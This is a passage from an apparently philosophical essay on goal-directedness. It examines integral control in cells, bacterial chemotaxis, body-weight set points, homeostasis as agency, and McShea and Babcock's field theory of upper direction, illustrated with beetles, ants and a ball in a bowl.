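This has the same form as the equation for the integral heater. The surplus of *Z*₁ over *Z*₂ adds up past errors, as the heater's output did, and it stops changing only when ⟨*X*⟩ equals the set point μ/θ, which is a ratio of two rate constants.

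That ratio doesn't depend on anything else in the cell. Briat and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 8,000 cells, with μ at 3 and θ at 1, so the controller should hold a protein at an average of three molecules per cell. After 25 seconds, they doubled the rate at which the cells made the protein from messenger RNA. The average rose, then returned to its original value. In a simpler design, where the protein only suppresses its own production, the average did not return.

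The derivation assumes that the averages settle, which Briat and colleagues prove for a large class of reaction networks. It also assumes that *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ disappear only in pairs. If a growing cell also dilutes each of them at a rate δ, the last equation gains a term −δ⟨*Z*₁ − *Z*₂⟩, and *X* settles somewhat away from μ/θ. A real cell may therefore only come close to its set point. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that a perfect return may be extremely rare in nature and that a near-perfect one may be good enough for a cell. Biologists have nonetheless built molecular integral controllers in the test tube and in mammalian cells, according to the titles of later work cited in *Noise in Biomolecular Systems* (2022).

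The target of three in this design is set by the ratio of μ to θ, and no molecule stands for that number. The rate μ might depend on how active one gene is, and θ on how readily *X* triggers the production of *Z*₂. If both rates double, the target stays the same. The ratio still works as a reference value, since a cell with a different ratio holds a different level and resists changes away from it. If a goal-directed system must contain a representation of its goal, then we have to decide whether this ratio counts as one. I think the ratio is a set point but hardly a representation, because nothing in the cell could be right or wrong about it.

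### Keeping a target and fixing one

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows that a system can be very good at returning to a value even when nothing protects the value itself. It swims in straight runs, and brief tumbles point it in new directions. When it meets more of an attractive chemical, it tumbles less often, so it tends to keep moving towards the source. After a while, the tumbling returns to its earlier frequency even though the chemical is still there. Biologists call this *adaptation*, and it leaves the cell ready to respond to the next change.

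Two enzymes bring the return about by changing the cell's chemical receptors. As *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains, CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, mainly to inactive receptors, which makes them more active. CheB removes tags mainly from active receptors, which makes them less active. The more active the receptors, the more the cell tumbles. Let *A* be the fraction of receptors that are active, *m* the average number of tags, and *R* and *B* the strengths of the two enzymes. A simplified equation for the tags is then

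d*m*/d*t* = *R*(1 − *A*) − *BA* = (*R* + *B*)(*R*/(*R* + *B*) − *A*).

This is integral control again, with the error accumulating in the tags. The tags stop changing only when *A* = *R*/(*R* + *B*), which depends on the amounts of the enzymes but not on the amount of attractant. If *R* is 1 and *B* is 3, the receptors return to 25 per cent activity after every stimulus. If the cell makes three times as much CheR, they return just as exactly to 50 per cent.

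In 1999 Uri Alon and colleagues at Princeton reported an experiment that tested this kind of mechanism against an older idea, that cells adapt exactly only because their protein levels are finely tuned. They deleted the gene for CheR and put it back on a small ring of DNA, where they could control its activity with a chemical and so vary the amount of CheR about a hundredfold. They then added a saturating dose of aspartate, an attractant, and used a computer to count tumbles in video of the swimming cells, with 100 to 400 cells for each data point. They measured the precision of adaptation by dividing the steady tumbling frequency of unstimulated cells by that of stimulated cells after adaptation, so a perfect return scores 1. Normal cells scored 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

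As CheR rose from about 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the time cells took to adapt fell from 23 minutes to about one minute, and their steady tumbling frequency rose roughly threefold. Adaptation stayed exact to within experimental error across this range and at about fifty times the normal level. It also stayed exact when Alon and colleagues changed the amounts of other proteins in the network.

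They also tested cells with a version of CheB that lacked the part through which the receptors' signalling enzyme normally boosts its activity. Many biologists had thought this feedback loop caused exact adaptation, but the altered cells still adapted exactly. The system has more than one feedback loop, and its steady behaviour had led people to credit the wrong one.

The cell returns to its earlier tumbling frequency because of the loop's structure, and its protein levels determine what that frequency is. Other experiments suggest that the return matters more to the cell than the frequency itself. Mutants that tumble at an unusual frequency but adapt normally find attractants about as well as normal cells do, whereas mutants that tumble at a nearly normal frequency but adapt only partially find them poorly. So although tumbling frequency is the best-regulated feature of the bacterium's swimming,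 keeping it at a certain value is a poor candidate for the bacterium's goal.

These results are averages over many cells. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* later reported measurements on single cells, in which precision varied with a standard deviation equal to 40 per cent of the mean, probably because cells differ in their mix of receptor types. A species can also protect the resting value itself, as well as the return to it. According to the model in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* has two additional feedback loops that make its resting state insensitive to the levels of CheR and CheB. Some other part of the cell would then have to fix the value.

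### Set points and settling points

Physiologists disagree about whether human body weight has a set point at all. Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues (2011) calculate in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* that an average man of 45 in western Europe uses about 5,180 megajoules of energy a year. If he gains the typical half a kilogram in that time, he has eaten only 13.8 megajoules more than he used, a difference of 0.27 per cent. Such a small difference could suggest that something in the body controls his weight very precisely.

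In 1953 the physiologist Gordon Kennedy proposed that body fat produces a signal, that the brain compares this signal with a target, and that any difference changes how much the animal eats or how much energy it uses. In 1994 biologists found a plausible signal, the hormone leptin, which fat cells release and which acts on brain regions that regulate energy balance. People without a working leptin gene are extremely hungry and become very obese.

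The alternative is that weight has only a settling point. Speakman and colleagues compare the body to a lake. Rain flows in, and water flows out faster when the lake is deeper at its outlet. After a storm, the level rises until outflow matches inflow, then falls when the weather returns to normal. Nothing measures the level or compares it with a target. Inflow still equals outflow once the level is steady, so a close match between eating and energy use is not evidence of control.

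Suppose a man weighs 70 kilograms and both eats and uses 12 megajoules a day. On a diet of 9 megajoules he loses weight, and because a smaller body needs less energy, his energy use falls too. He stops losing weight when he uses 9 megajoules. If energy use were strictly proportional to weight, this would happen at 52.5 kilograms. When he goes back to eating 12 megajoules, he gains weight until he uses 12 megajoules again, at 70 kilograms. Speakman and colleagues point out that an observer could easily think he had been defending a weight of 70 kilograms, although nothing in this account of him stores that number.

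An observer who watches a lake and a well-controlled tank recover from single disturbances will see both return to their old levels. Both are persistent and plastic with respect to those levels. The same equation can also describe a system with a controller and one without. The proportional heater supplied heat at the rate *K*(*r* − *T*), and heat would flow at the same rate through a wall from a neighbouring flat kept at 20°C. If that wall conducts nine times as well as the outside wall, the room settles at 18°C when it is 0°C outside, without any heater, sensor or controller.

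A disturbance that lasts is more revealing. If someone pumps water out of a lake day after day, the level falls and stays down. Integral control would bring the level back while the pump was still running. SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, work rather like the pump because they make patients lose sugar in their urine without noticing. The patients lose less weight than the lost energy would predict. Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani (2025), in *Body weight regulation models in humans*, regard this as strong support for an active response. But the patients still lose some weight, so the response is only partial. These findings rule out a purely passive system like the lake but don't show that a set point exists.

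One can also interfere with the signal. A warm lamp makes a thermostat's sensor read too high, whereas a lake has no sensor to interfere with. People who lack leptin are in effect a natural experiment of this kind, and their obesity is good evidence that some feedback loop involves the hormone. But obese people generally have plenty of leptin, and injecting more reduces their weight far less than one would expect if it were the main signal to a set point.

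Other evidence is just as mixed. In the Minnesota starvation experiment of the 1940s, volunteers on very little food lost a quarter of their weight and then levelled off, as the lake model predicts. But when the restriction ended, they overate and regained weight fast instead of drifting back on their old diet. A later analysis found that those who had lost more of their fat and muscle overate more. A fixed set point, however, does not easily explain the spread of obesity since the 1980s, or why people tend to gain weight after they marry or move from Asia to a western country. One could reply that the set point has moved, but Speakman and colleagues object that a point that changes with marital status is not "set".

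Their answer seems too quick to me, because a set point can move and still be a set point, as the body's temperature target does in a fever. But saying that the set point moved explains nothing unless we have evidence other than the person's weight for when and why it moved. *Fatness and fitness* provides part of that explanation with an evolutionary model in which animals try to gain reserves when their reserves are below a critical level that changes with the food supply.

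A third model, the *dual intervention point* model, replaces the single target with two limits. The body responds strongly only when weight falls below the lower limit or rises above the upper one. Between them, habits and surroundings determine weight. The model's supporters suggest that the danger of starvation set the lower limit and the danger of predators set the upper one. Once humans had little to fear from predators, the upper limit could drift upwards at random, further in some families than in others. The model resembles Ashby's, which also has limits and no preferred value between them. It does not easily explain why many obese people struggle to lose even 5 per cent of their weight, when they should be far above their lower limit.

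Whether body weight has a set point remains an open question. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, preferred the idea of a settling point because a set point for weight had proved hard to find, while *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* found no consensus. Speakman and Hall (2023) list seven models, including one in which the apparent regulation is an illusion. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues note that nobody has identified the regulated variable, which could be fat, muscle, stored carbohydrate or something else. They propose to underfeed very lean and obese people and compare how strongly their bodies resist weight loss. Both groups should resist about equally if there is a set point, but the lean group should resist more if there are two intervention points.

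### Is homeostasis enough for agency?

Some writers treat self-regulation as the beginning of agency. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, contrast a ball at rest in a pit with a system that must keep using energy to stay far from equilibrium. They compare a leaf, which goes where the wind blows it, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind.

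This makes a good case that homeostasis is sufficient for agency. A homeostatic system maintains a condition that its surroundings would otherwise destroy, and it varies what it does to suit the disturbance. It can also fail by a standard that doesn't depend on an observer, because it dies outside its limits. A person who eats when hungry or moves into the shade is doing the same thing by more elaborate means. If we call that person an agent, it's hard to say where something new appeared between the simplest living thing and the person.

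The thermostat meets the first two conditions. Without the boiler, a room at 20°C in January would soon be as cold as the street, and the boiler runs for longer when the wind picks up. So if "homeostasis" means only that a system regulates some variable, the thermostat is an agent, and calling something an agent means that it contains a negative feedback loop. Busseniers and colleagues would not accept this, because they hold that a thermostat's designers imposed its goal, and they speak of agency only where the goal is intrinsic to the system. They also count the balance between predators and prey as negative feedback, but presumably do not think that the predators and prey together form an agent.

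Ashby's stricter definition works better here. It counts a system as homeostatic only if the system regulates the conditions of its own survival, which a thermostat does not do. Room temperature may be an essential variable for the resident's houseplants, but it is not one for the thermostat, which will keep working if the resident turns the dial down to 5°C for the winter.

But a laptop passes the stricter test. It measures the temperature of its processor and speeds up its fan when the processor gets hot. Otherwise the processor could overheat and fail. The laptop therefore keeps one of its own essential variables within limits, yet few people would call it an agent because of its fan. A defender of the test could call the laptop a very simple agent and accept the consequences. Or he could reply that the laptop does not survive in the relevant sense, because it does nothing to make or repair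 its processor and the fan only delays the processor's failure. The second reply is more attractive, but a defender who gives it adds self-production to the test and so concedes that homeostasis was not enough.

A similar difficulty arises inside a person. Briat and colleagues cite evidence that mammals use integral control to keep their blood calcium steady. The woman driving to the post office is regulating her calcium the whole way there, but not in the sense that she is posting a letter. If regulating an essential variable were enough to make an agent, her calcium and blood pressure systems would each be agents. The agent may well be the whole organism these systems belong to, but then what makes her an agent is partly how the systems belong together, which no single control loop explains. Her survival also does not depend on the errand, since her essential variables will stay within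 their limits even if the letter never arrives.

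## Upper direction: guidance by a larger containing structure

In 2012 McShea argued that goal-directed systems consist of a small entity that moves or changes inside a larger structure, and that the larger structure directs it. For example, a homing torpedo's feedback loop includes the sound that travels from the ship through the water, so the torpedo has nothing to steer by if the ship goes silent. McShea's theory concentrates on that sound, while accounts of purpose based on feedback concentrate on the equipment on board the torpedo.

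### The helium balloon

In Duke University's *Teleology*, McShea explains upper direction with a helium balloon that hangs still in the middle of a room. Inside it, helium atoms bounce off one another and occasionally off the plastic skin. McShea moves the balloon 3 centimetres to the left and lets go, so the average position of the atoms shifts by the same amount. Any one atom may well have moved to the right in the meantime because of its collisions. But if we followed it for long enough, we would find that its average position had also shifted 3 centimetres to the left.

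McShea divides the causes of the atom's movement into two. *Upper direction* is the influence of the larger containing structure on the average movement of an entity inside it. Here, that average movement is the shift of 3 centimetres. McShea calls the rest of the movement, which comes from local collisions, *free*. Freedom in this sense has nothing to do with choice. Even if each collision followed strictly from the one before, the atom's darting about would still be free because the balloon's movement does not account for it.

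In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) contrast upper direction with *lateral direction*, in which things of about the same size act on each other, as when one billiard ball hits another. Lateral direction is everywhere, but they argue that it does not produce persistence or plasticity. If the struck ball then runs over a crumb and changes course, nothing about the original collision will return it to its original course.

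The balloon example illustrates only direction from above, and McShea does not want to call the helium atom goal-directed. A goal-directed entity also needs freedom to wander off, as well as upper direction to bring it back. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, therefore places goal-directed behaviour at intermediate levels of both.

"Downward causation" is the more familiar name for the influence of a whole on its parts. McShea avoids the term because philosophers disagree about whether a whole has causal powers of its own or only its parts do. A reductionist could say that the hands push molecules of plastic, which push helium atoms, and that "the balloon moved the atom" is only a convenient abbreviation. McShea rejects reductionism, but he tells reductionists they can treat upper direction as such an abbreviation. He does not always avoid the term, and elsewhere describes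 the balloon as showing a form of downward causation. His neutrality is reasonable as long as the theory only describes how things move, but it is harder to maintain once he and Babcock claim that the containing structure, not the machinery inside the entity, guides it.

### How containment produces persistence and plasticity

McShea treats persistence and plasticity as typical signs of goal-directedness that a theory has to explain, not as its definition. The torpedo shows both because the sound of the ship is present over a wide area. The torpedo can find a course to the ship from many launching points in that area, and a current that drags it sideways only brings it to another place where it can detect the sound. This also explains why the torpedo can no longer recover if a current carries it beyond the range of the sound.

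This gives McShea an answer to the worry about backward causation. The torpedo responds to sound that already fills the water around it, though it seems to respond to a future collision. He suggests that we mistake something spread out in space for something ahead in time. His answer is compatible with the cybernetic one, that a present error causes the behavior, because the torpedo measures its error from the sound.

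In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) compare two watches. When an old mechanical watch loses two minutes, it stays two minutes slow until its owner resets it. A modern watch that receives a Bluetooth signal from a phone corrects itself wherever its owner goes, because the signal goes too. Both watches contain elaborate machinery, but only the modern one receives an external signal that it can use to correct errors.

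An entity inside such a structure also needs parts that respond to it in the right way. A plank floating near the torpedo is surrounded by the same sound but does not turn towards the ship, because it has no parts that respond to the sound. The theory therefore has to account for mechanism as well.

### Fields, entities and mechanisms

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) use a three-level scheme, taken from the theoretical biologist Stanley Salthe, to provide that place. The goal-directed entity is at the middle level. Above the entity is a *field*, any physically extended structure that directs an entity contained in it. Below the entity is the mechanism, the parts that let it respond. The scheme applies to four of the test cases as follows.

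| Entity | Field | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Sound spreading from the ship | Microphones, circuits and rudder |
| Bacterium | Chemical gradient around the food | Receptors and flagella |
| Dung beetle | Light from the Milky Way | Eyes, brain and legs |
| Ball in a bowl | Gravity, acting through the bowl's surface | None to speak of |

"Field" and "mechanism" name roles, so one thing can fill both. A cell in a growing tissue is part of the mechanism by which the tissue develops, and it is also a field for the molecules inside it. Several fields can also direct an entity at once. A muscle cell in an embryo lies within a muscle, a developing leg, the embryo as a whole and the mother, and each of these may direct what it contains.

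The word "field" here covers far more than the fields of physics. A field can be solid, like the sloping bank that returns rainwater to a lake. McShea treats a person's wants as fields, and Babcock and McShea include the electrical patterns that guide regeneration in flatworms. Their most surprising example is a population of mosquitoes. Caribou herds in the Arctic move partly to escape biting insects. The mosquitoes of the Alaskan Arctic weigh about 96 million pounds in total at their summer peak and can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. The herd drifts towards places where mosquitoes are less dense, much as a bacterium drifts away from a harmful chemical. Babcock and McShea therefore count the whole population as a field, rather than treating each caribou as reacting only to the insects on its own skin, even though a caribou is far larger than any one mosquito. Such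 examples leave the theory open to the objection that too many things would count as goal-directed.

The definition of a field also changes how we should understand the balloon. McShea originally took the directing structure to be the whole balloon, including the gas, so an atom was part of what directed it. In the later scheme, the entity must not be part of the field's machinery, so the field is the plastic skin alone. This is an improvement, because a wall pushing on what it encloses isn't puzzling. But it also makes upper direction less distinctive. The skin moves the atoms by colliding with those that reach it, and the effect is "upper" only because the skin is large and surrounds all of them.

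The thermostat is harder to fit into the scheme, because the air in a room does not travel anywhere to reach 20°C. McShea treats the air's temperature as the entity, which moves along a scale. That scale is a simple *state space*, the set of all the conditions a system could be in. In a house with both heating and cooling, the equipment pushes the temperature up from any point below the setting and down from any point above it. These pushes form a structure that extends along the whole scale, so the temperature is always inside it and can reach 20°C from 5°C or from 28°C, as the torpedo can reach the ship from the north or the south.

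The house also physically contains the air. McShea thinks this is not a coincidence, but he grants that physical containment is only one way to achieve upper direction in a state space. That concession weakens the contrast with cybernetics, because for the thermostat, the field and the feedback loop seem to be two descriptions of the same thing. The structure of pushes is what the control loop does at each temperature, and an engineer could draw it as a graph of heating power against temperature.

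### Evolution as movement in a field

The theory's most ambitious application is to evolution. McShea argues that most of evolution's proposed large-scale trends, such as the increase in body size, would count as goal-directed if they occurred and selection or some other physical field drove them, although biology teachers warn students that evolution has no goals. The goal-directed entity is a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants, and the field is its ecology, which can direct the lineage without intention or foresight. Babcock and McShea describe an ecological field as a web of physical and biological factors that directs organisms and lineages.

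McShea's example is the white-throated rail of Madagascar, which colonised the island of Aldabra more than 130,000 years ago. The island probably had no predators, so the birds could feed and nest on the ground, and their descendants lost the ability to fly. Rising seas later submerged the island and wiped them out. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled there again, and they too lost flight. McShea counts this as plasticity, because lineages with separate starting points reached the same state. He also counts it as persistence, assuming that random variation often took the birds off the path to flightlessness and selection brought them back.

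McShea excludes trends that have no physical field behind them. The variation among a group of species cannot fall below zero, so a group that starts out uniform can only stay uniform or become more varied. He does not call the resulting trend goal-directed, because the limit is mathematical. But if birds start out so small that any smaller body would lose heat too fast, their average size may rise only because they can get larger but not smaller. McShea calls that trend goal-directed, because the lower limit is physical.

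McShea accepts that calling ecology a field restates natural selection, but he says the restatement brings out what a lineage has in common with a bacterium in a food gradient. The comparison is illuminating for the rail, though two colonisations are a small sample and he infers the persistence from the theory of selection. It is less convincing for the birds that can only vary upwards, because nothing directs their size away from the lower limit. A lineage that grew large by chance would have no tendency to return to any particular size.

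### An equation for direction and freedom

The following equation makes it easier to examine the balance that McShea describes. It is an illustration added here and does not come from him:

d*x* = −*k*(*x* − *m*)d*t* + *σ*d*W*.

Here *x* is the entity's position along a line, *m* is the position towards which the field directs it, and *k* is the strength of that direction. The last term is the free part of the movement. It adds random pushes, d*W*, which are equally likely to go either way, and *σ* sets their size. Suppose *k* is 0.5 per second and the entity starts 10 centimetres from *m*. The random pushes cancel out on average, so the average displacement from *m* after *t* seconds is 10e^(−*kt*) centimetres, or about 1.35 centimetres after 4 seconds. If someone shifts the field 3 centimetres to the left, *m* shifts with it, and the entity's average position follows.

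The table compares this case with two extremes, with *σ* set to 2 centimetres per square root of a second. The third column gives the long-run standard deviation of the entity's position around *m*, and the last gives the chance that an entity 1 centimetre from *m* will have moved in the direction of *m* a second later.

| *k* (per second) | Average displacement after 4 seconds | Long-run spread | Chance of moving towards *m* |
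|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | Grows without limit | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.35 cm | 2 cm | 60% |
| 50 | Almost 0 | 0.2 cm | Almost 100% |

When *k* is 0, the entity has only freedom, so it wanders further and further and is no more likely to approach *m* than to move away from it. When *k* is 50, it has almost only direction and stays very close to *m*, like a screw in a ship's deck, which goes wherever the ship goes though no one says it seeks the ship. The entity in the middle row behaves most like an animal or a torpedo, which strays and then corrects its course.

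But no quantity in the table is highest for the middle entity. The last column, which tracks persistence as Lee and McShea measure it, rises with *k*. If someone dragged the strongly directed entity 10 centimetres away, it would come back faster than the other two. McShea is right that we can observe an entity's persistence only if it wanders or somebody pushes it. It doesn't follow that an entity needs freedom to *be* persistent, just as a glass doesn't have to fall to be fragile. The requirement of balance may better describe which systems strike us as purposeful than what makes them recover.

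The same equation describes a proportional controller. In the room with the proportional heater, where the walls had a strength of 1, the heater a strength of 9 and the set point was 20°C, the temperature obeys

d*T*/d*t* = −10(*T* − *m*), with *m* = 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × *T*ₒᵤₜ,

if one unit of heat warms the room by one degree. Draughts and opening doors add the random term. On a freezing day *m* is 18°C, as before. Someone who had only a record of the temperature could estimate *k* and *m* from it, but could not tell whether a dial, a sound in the water or the shape of a bowl had determined *m*.

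Cybernetics and field theory therefore agree about the behaviour but disagree about what supplies *m*. Cybernetics, at least in its repaired version, attributes it to a reference value inside the system, while McShea attributes it to the surrounding structure. In this room both are partly right, because the dial contributes nine-tenths of *m* and the weather one-tenth. With an integral controller, the weather would contribute nothing and the dial alone would set *m*.

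### Beetles that cannot see the sky and cells in the wrong place

If a field supplies guidance, removing the field should remove the guidance even though the entity's machinery still works. Marie Dacke and colleagues tested this on dung beetles in 2013. Babcock and McShea recount that the experimenters put small shields on some beetles' heads to block their view of the night sky. The shielded beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths.

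The shields hid every star, so this result alone does not show that the Milky Way in particular matters. Dacke and colleagues also tested beetles in a planetarium, where the beetles kept to their course as well under a projection of the Milky Way alone as under a full starry sky. Together the experiments make a strong case that a beetle's brain and legs alone cannot keep it straight over rough ground, and that light from the Milky Way can provide the guidance it needs. The relevant field must be the starlight around the beetle. Babcock and McShea say that the beetle is "within" the Milky Way, but so is everything on Earth, and the beetle was still within it when the shield blocked the light.

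In sea urchin embryos, experimenters have moved the entity and left the field in place. The early embryo is a hollow ball. McClay, Armstrong and Hardin (1992), in *Pattern formation during gastrulation in the sea urchin embryo*, describe how the primary mesenchyme cells, which later build the skeleton, leave the wall at the embryo's lower end, migrate along the lining of the cavity and eventually form a ring. Ettensohn and McClay (1986), in *The regulation of primary mesenchyme cell migration in the sea urchin embryo*, dyed some of these cells to track them and injected them into the cavities of other embryos. In hosts at the stage when their own mesenchyme cells begin to migrate, the donor cells moved to the lower region and joined the host's cells in the ring.

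This is good evidence of plasticity. Instructions for a fixed route would not have brought the donor cells to the ring from a new starting point, so something in the host must have affected where they went. Babcock and McShea cite later work by Ettensohn as evidence that a field spanning much of the embryo guides the cells. The transplants fit that explanation, but they also fit others. The host's own cells could have attracted the donor cells, which would be closer to lateral direction, since the cells are all about the same size. Or the donor cells could have crawled at random and stopped when they touched a suitable patch of the lining, in which case the patch would not have guided them from a distance.

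Lee and McShea's proposed measure of plasticity could help here because it considers the length of a cell's path as well as its arrival. If a field guides the cells all the way, a cell that starts twice as far from the ring should need a path about twice as long. A cell that searches at random would usually travel many times the straight-line distance, and its path length would depend heavily on chance. An experimenter could use the measure to distinguish guidance from a random search, but not to distinguish a field in the lining from attraction by other cells. That would require removing the host's own migrating cells and seeing whether the donor cells still reached the ring.

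### Does guidance have to come from outside?

Babcock and McShea go further than the experiments and argue in *An externalist teleology* that guidance always comes from outside the guided entity.

1. A persistent and plastic entity has to move differently depending on where it is in relation to its target.
2. It therefore needs information about where the target lies, wherever it starts and wherever it strays.
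3. Its internal parts do not have this information.
4. They could manage without it only if they contained instructions for every possible journey, and such a system would be hopelessly fragile.
5. A structure that extends over the whole region can provide the information everywhere.

So guidance comes from a larger structure outside the entity.

The third premise is easy to accept for the torpedo, whose circuits contain nothing about where the ship is. It is more controversial for embryos, because biologists often say that genes guide development. Babcock and McShea reply that genes are inside single cells and contain no map of the body. In a young fruit fly, gradients of molecules extend across the whole embryo and guide how it divides into segments and where its head and limbs form. The cells make the molecules, but a cell's place in the gradient determines what it becomes.

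This reply explains how a cell can respond to its position. But Babcock and McShea also accept that it is mainly the genes that determine whether an embryo becomes a monkey or a bat. If so, the genes do a great deal to determine the target, even if no cell could reach its place without a gradient. "Guidance" can mean information about *where* the target is or whatever determines *what* the target is. The argument shows, at most, that guidance in the first sense comes from outside.

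They support the fourth premise with the example of a self-driving car that has no map or satellite signal. The car would need to store every turn of the steering wheel for every possible trip, and one error would ruin the trip. An embryo that worked this way would need instructions accurate to the micrometre and the microsecond. They claim that this would be terrible engineering and that organisms do not work like that, but not that it is impossible.

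Desert ants show another possibility. After a winding search for food, an ant can run almost straight back to its nest by *path integration*, keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has travelled. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues let ants walk to a feeder, then lengthened some ants' legs with stilts and shortened others'. On the way home, the ants on stilts went past the nest and the ants with shortened legs stopped before they reached it, as we would expect if they measured distance by their steps. The ants take their compass directions from the sky, but gerbils can return directly to the nest in darkness, judging both turns and distances from their own movement.

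The ant finds its way home using one stored direction and distance, which it updates as it walks, without a signal from the nest or instructions for every possible journey. This is enough for plasticity, since the ant can set off home from wherever its search ends, and for some persistence, since it can go round an obstacle and correct for the detour. The fourth premise leaves out this possibility, and a system that works this way need not be hopelessly fragile. Sunflowers, which Babcock and McShea use to show that guidance is external, raise a similar difficulty. A young sunflower follows the sun across the sky by day, but at night it turns back to the east without sunlight to guide it, apparently with the help of an internal clock.

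A field theorist can fairly reply that the ant misses its nest if an experimenter picks it up at the feeder and puts it down somewhere else. It runs in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searches an empty patch of sand. It cannot correct for a disturbance it did not register, but it could if the smell of the nest reached it in its new place. A field therefore provides a kind of persistence that a stored total cannot, and field theory explains why.

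This reply defends a more modest version of the theory. Babcock and McShea say they are reporting a regularity among goal-directed systems, not necessary and sufficient conditions, and a regularity can hold despite some exceptions. But in the same article they say that goal-directed entities are never directed internally, and the gerbil in the dark is evidence against that.

McShea and Babcock could still answer that the gerbil's stored direction lies outside the muscles it guides, since they insist that "internal" and "external" make sense only in relation to a stated level. A gradient that spans an embryo is inside the embryo but outside each cell, and elsewhere they use fields inside an organism to explain agency. This works well for the gradient, which is larger than the cells and surrounds them, but nobody has shown that a gerbil's stored direction is related in this way to the processes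 it guides. If we call it a field simply because it guides something, the claim that fields do the guiding becomes true by definition.

### A direction to steer by

The dung beetle seems to be the theory's best case, but beetles that leave the same pile under the same sky set off on different bearings, and each then keeps to its own. The sky alone therefore does not determine a beetle's course. It appears to provide a reference direction, as a compass needle does for a hiker, which lets the beetle detect that it has turned 30 degrees off course.

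McShea and Babcock come close to this description when they call the Milky Way a reference marker that the beetle's neural mechanisms can use to navigate. They could add that the beetle's goal is to get away from the pile and that any bearing will do. The beetle would then be free to choose its bearing, and upper direction would guide it after that. This fits the theory well and would help explain why beetles take different bearings, since beetles that scatter are less likely to meet and fight over a ball.

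But the sky contains no information about where the pile is. Suppose a beetle is rolling its ball north from the pile, and an experimenter moves both beetle and ball to a spot just south of the pile. If the beetle steers only by the stars, it will keep rolling north, back into the crowd it was escaping. The beetle persists in keeping its bearing, which usually takes it away from the pile.

Babcock and McShea give a better reply when they discuss an organism that moves towards light at one stage of its life and away from it at another, because a gene has changed state. They answer the objection that the gene directs the movement by distinguishing two systems. The light directs the organism's movement at both stages, and if the change in the gene is itself goal-directed, some larger field inside the organism probably directs that change. Similarly, the sky would direct how the beetle keeps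 its course, and something else would direct how it came to have that course.

Separating the two systems is sensible, and it protects the claim that the beetle needs the sky. But the light is the same whether the organism approaches it or flees, so the light cannot explain why brightness is the target at one stage and darkness at the other. In the equation, this switch comes from changing the sign of *k*, which turns *m* from a place the entity approaches into one it leaves, and the change happens inside the organism. Babcock and McShea can trace the gene's state back to a field in the embryo, and that field back to the ecology in which the species evolved. This may well explain how the organism came to respond as it does. But, as McShea says of the swimming bacterium, natural selection does not guide a beetle while it rolls its ball. The beetle measures *x* using directions the stars provide,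 but it carries *m* itself.

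## Telling a goal from a resting state

A dung beetle recovers its bearing after a stone turns it aside, and a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. Most people would say that only the beetle is after anything. Each of the following claims is plausible, but they cannot all be true:

- A ball in a bowl is persistent and plastic with respect to the bottom of the bowl.
- Anything that is persistent and plastic with respect to a state has that state as a goal.
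- A ball in a bowl has no goal.

The ball is one of many systems that settle into a steady state. Bedau uses the term *equilibrium problem* for the search for a condition that excludes the ones without goals. We can't exclude every system that settles into a steady state. In a simplified example of Nagel's, a mammal's kidneys take water out of its blood and its muscles release water into it, which keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water. That is an equilibrium too, and Bedau and Nagel both count the system as goal-directed.

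Hardly anyone denies that the ball is persistent and plastic. Tugby's definition requires a persistent system to make compensating changes, and the bowl pushes the ball to the right when it is on the left, and pushes harder the further up the side it is. Anyone who denies that this is compensation has to say what more compensation requires, and any answer adds a condition on having a goal. So we have to either accept that the ball has a goal or deny that persistence and plasticity are enough for one.

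### Accepting that the ball has a goal

Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, accepts that the ball is goal-directed, though only just. He develops McShea's suggestion that we deny the ball a goal because its behaviour no longer mystifies us. If someone discovered a law of nature that predicted a bacterium's path to food almost perfectly, the bacterium would start to look as mechanical as a falling rock. But it would behave exactly as it did before, so if it was goal-directed before the discovery, it would still be goal-directed afterwards. By the same reasoning, Newton cannot have taken away falling bodies' goal by explaining why they fall.

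This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a physical explanation rules out a goal, but it doesn't show that falling bodies ever had one. If you hear tapping at the window at night and find that a branch is causing it, the tapping is the same as before, but you have learned that nobody was trying to get in.

Babcock also argues that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that something is more goal-directed the more freely it can leave its course and return to it. A rock falling down a well can hardly leave its course. A ball may circle the bowl for several seconds, and a torpedo or a developing embryo can recover from much larger deviations. The ball can therefore count as goal-directed, but less so than the embryo.

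Finding a measure that gives this ranking is difficult. A falling rock would score almost perfectly on Lee and McShea's measures of persistence and plasticity, because it always moves towards the bottom of the well by the shortest path. A bacterium that keeps tumbling off course would score much lower. Lee and McShea did not intend their measures for disputed cases, but Babcock needs one that covers rocks.

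McShea and Babcock later measured the degree of goal-directedness differently, by counting the levels at which one thing directs another inside it and the types of parts. The ball is a solid object in a gravitational field, with nothing relevant nested inside it. The beetle has many levels and separate systems for rolling its ball, avoiding obstacles and detecting smells. This puts the rock and the ball at the bottom, as intended. But it measures complexity, so an elaborate thermostat would count as more goal-directed than a simple one that controlled the room's temperature equally well.

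Babcock treats Ernst Mayr as a partial ally. Mayr called a process *teleomatic* if it reaches its end automatically, by natural law, as when hot iron cools or a falling object hits the ground. Babcock takes this to grant a falling rock some slight goal-directedness. But in *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) writes that although such processes may have an end point, they "never have a goal". A rainstorm, for example, ends without aiming to. Mayr therefore agrees with those who think a goal requires more than persistence and plasticity.

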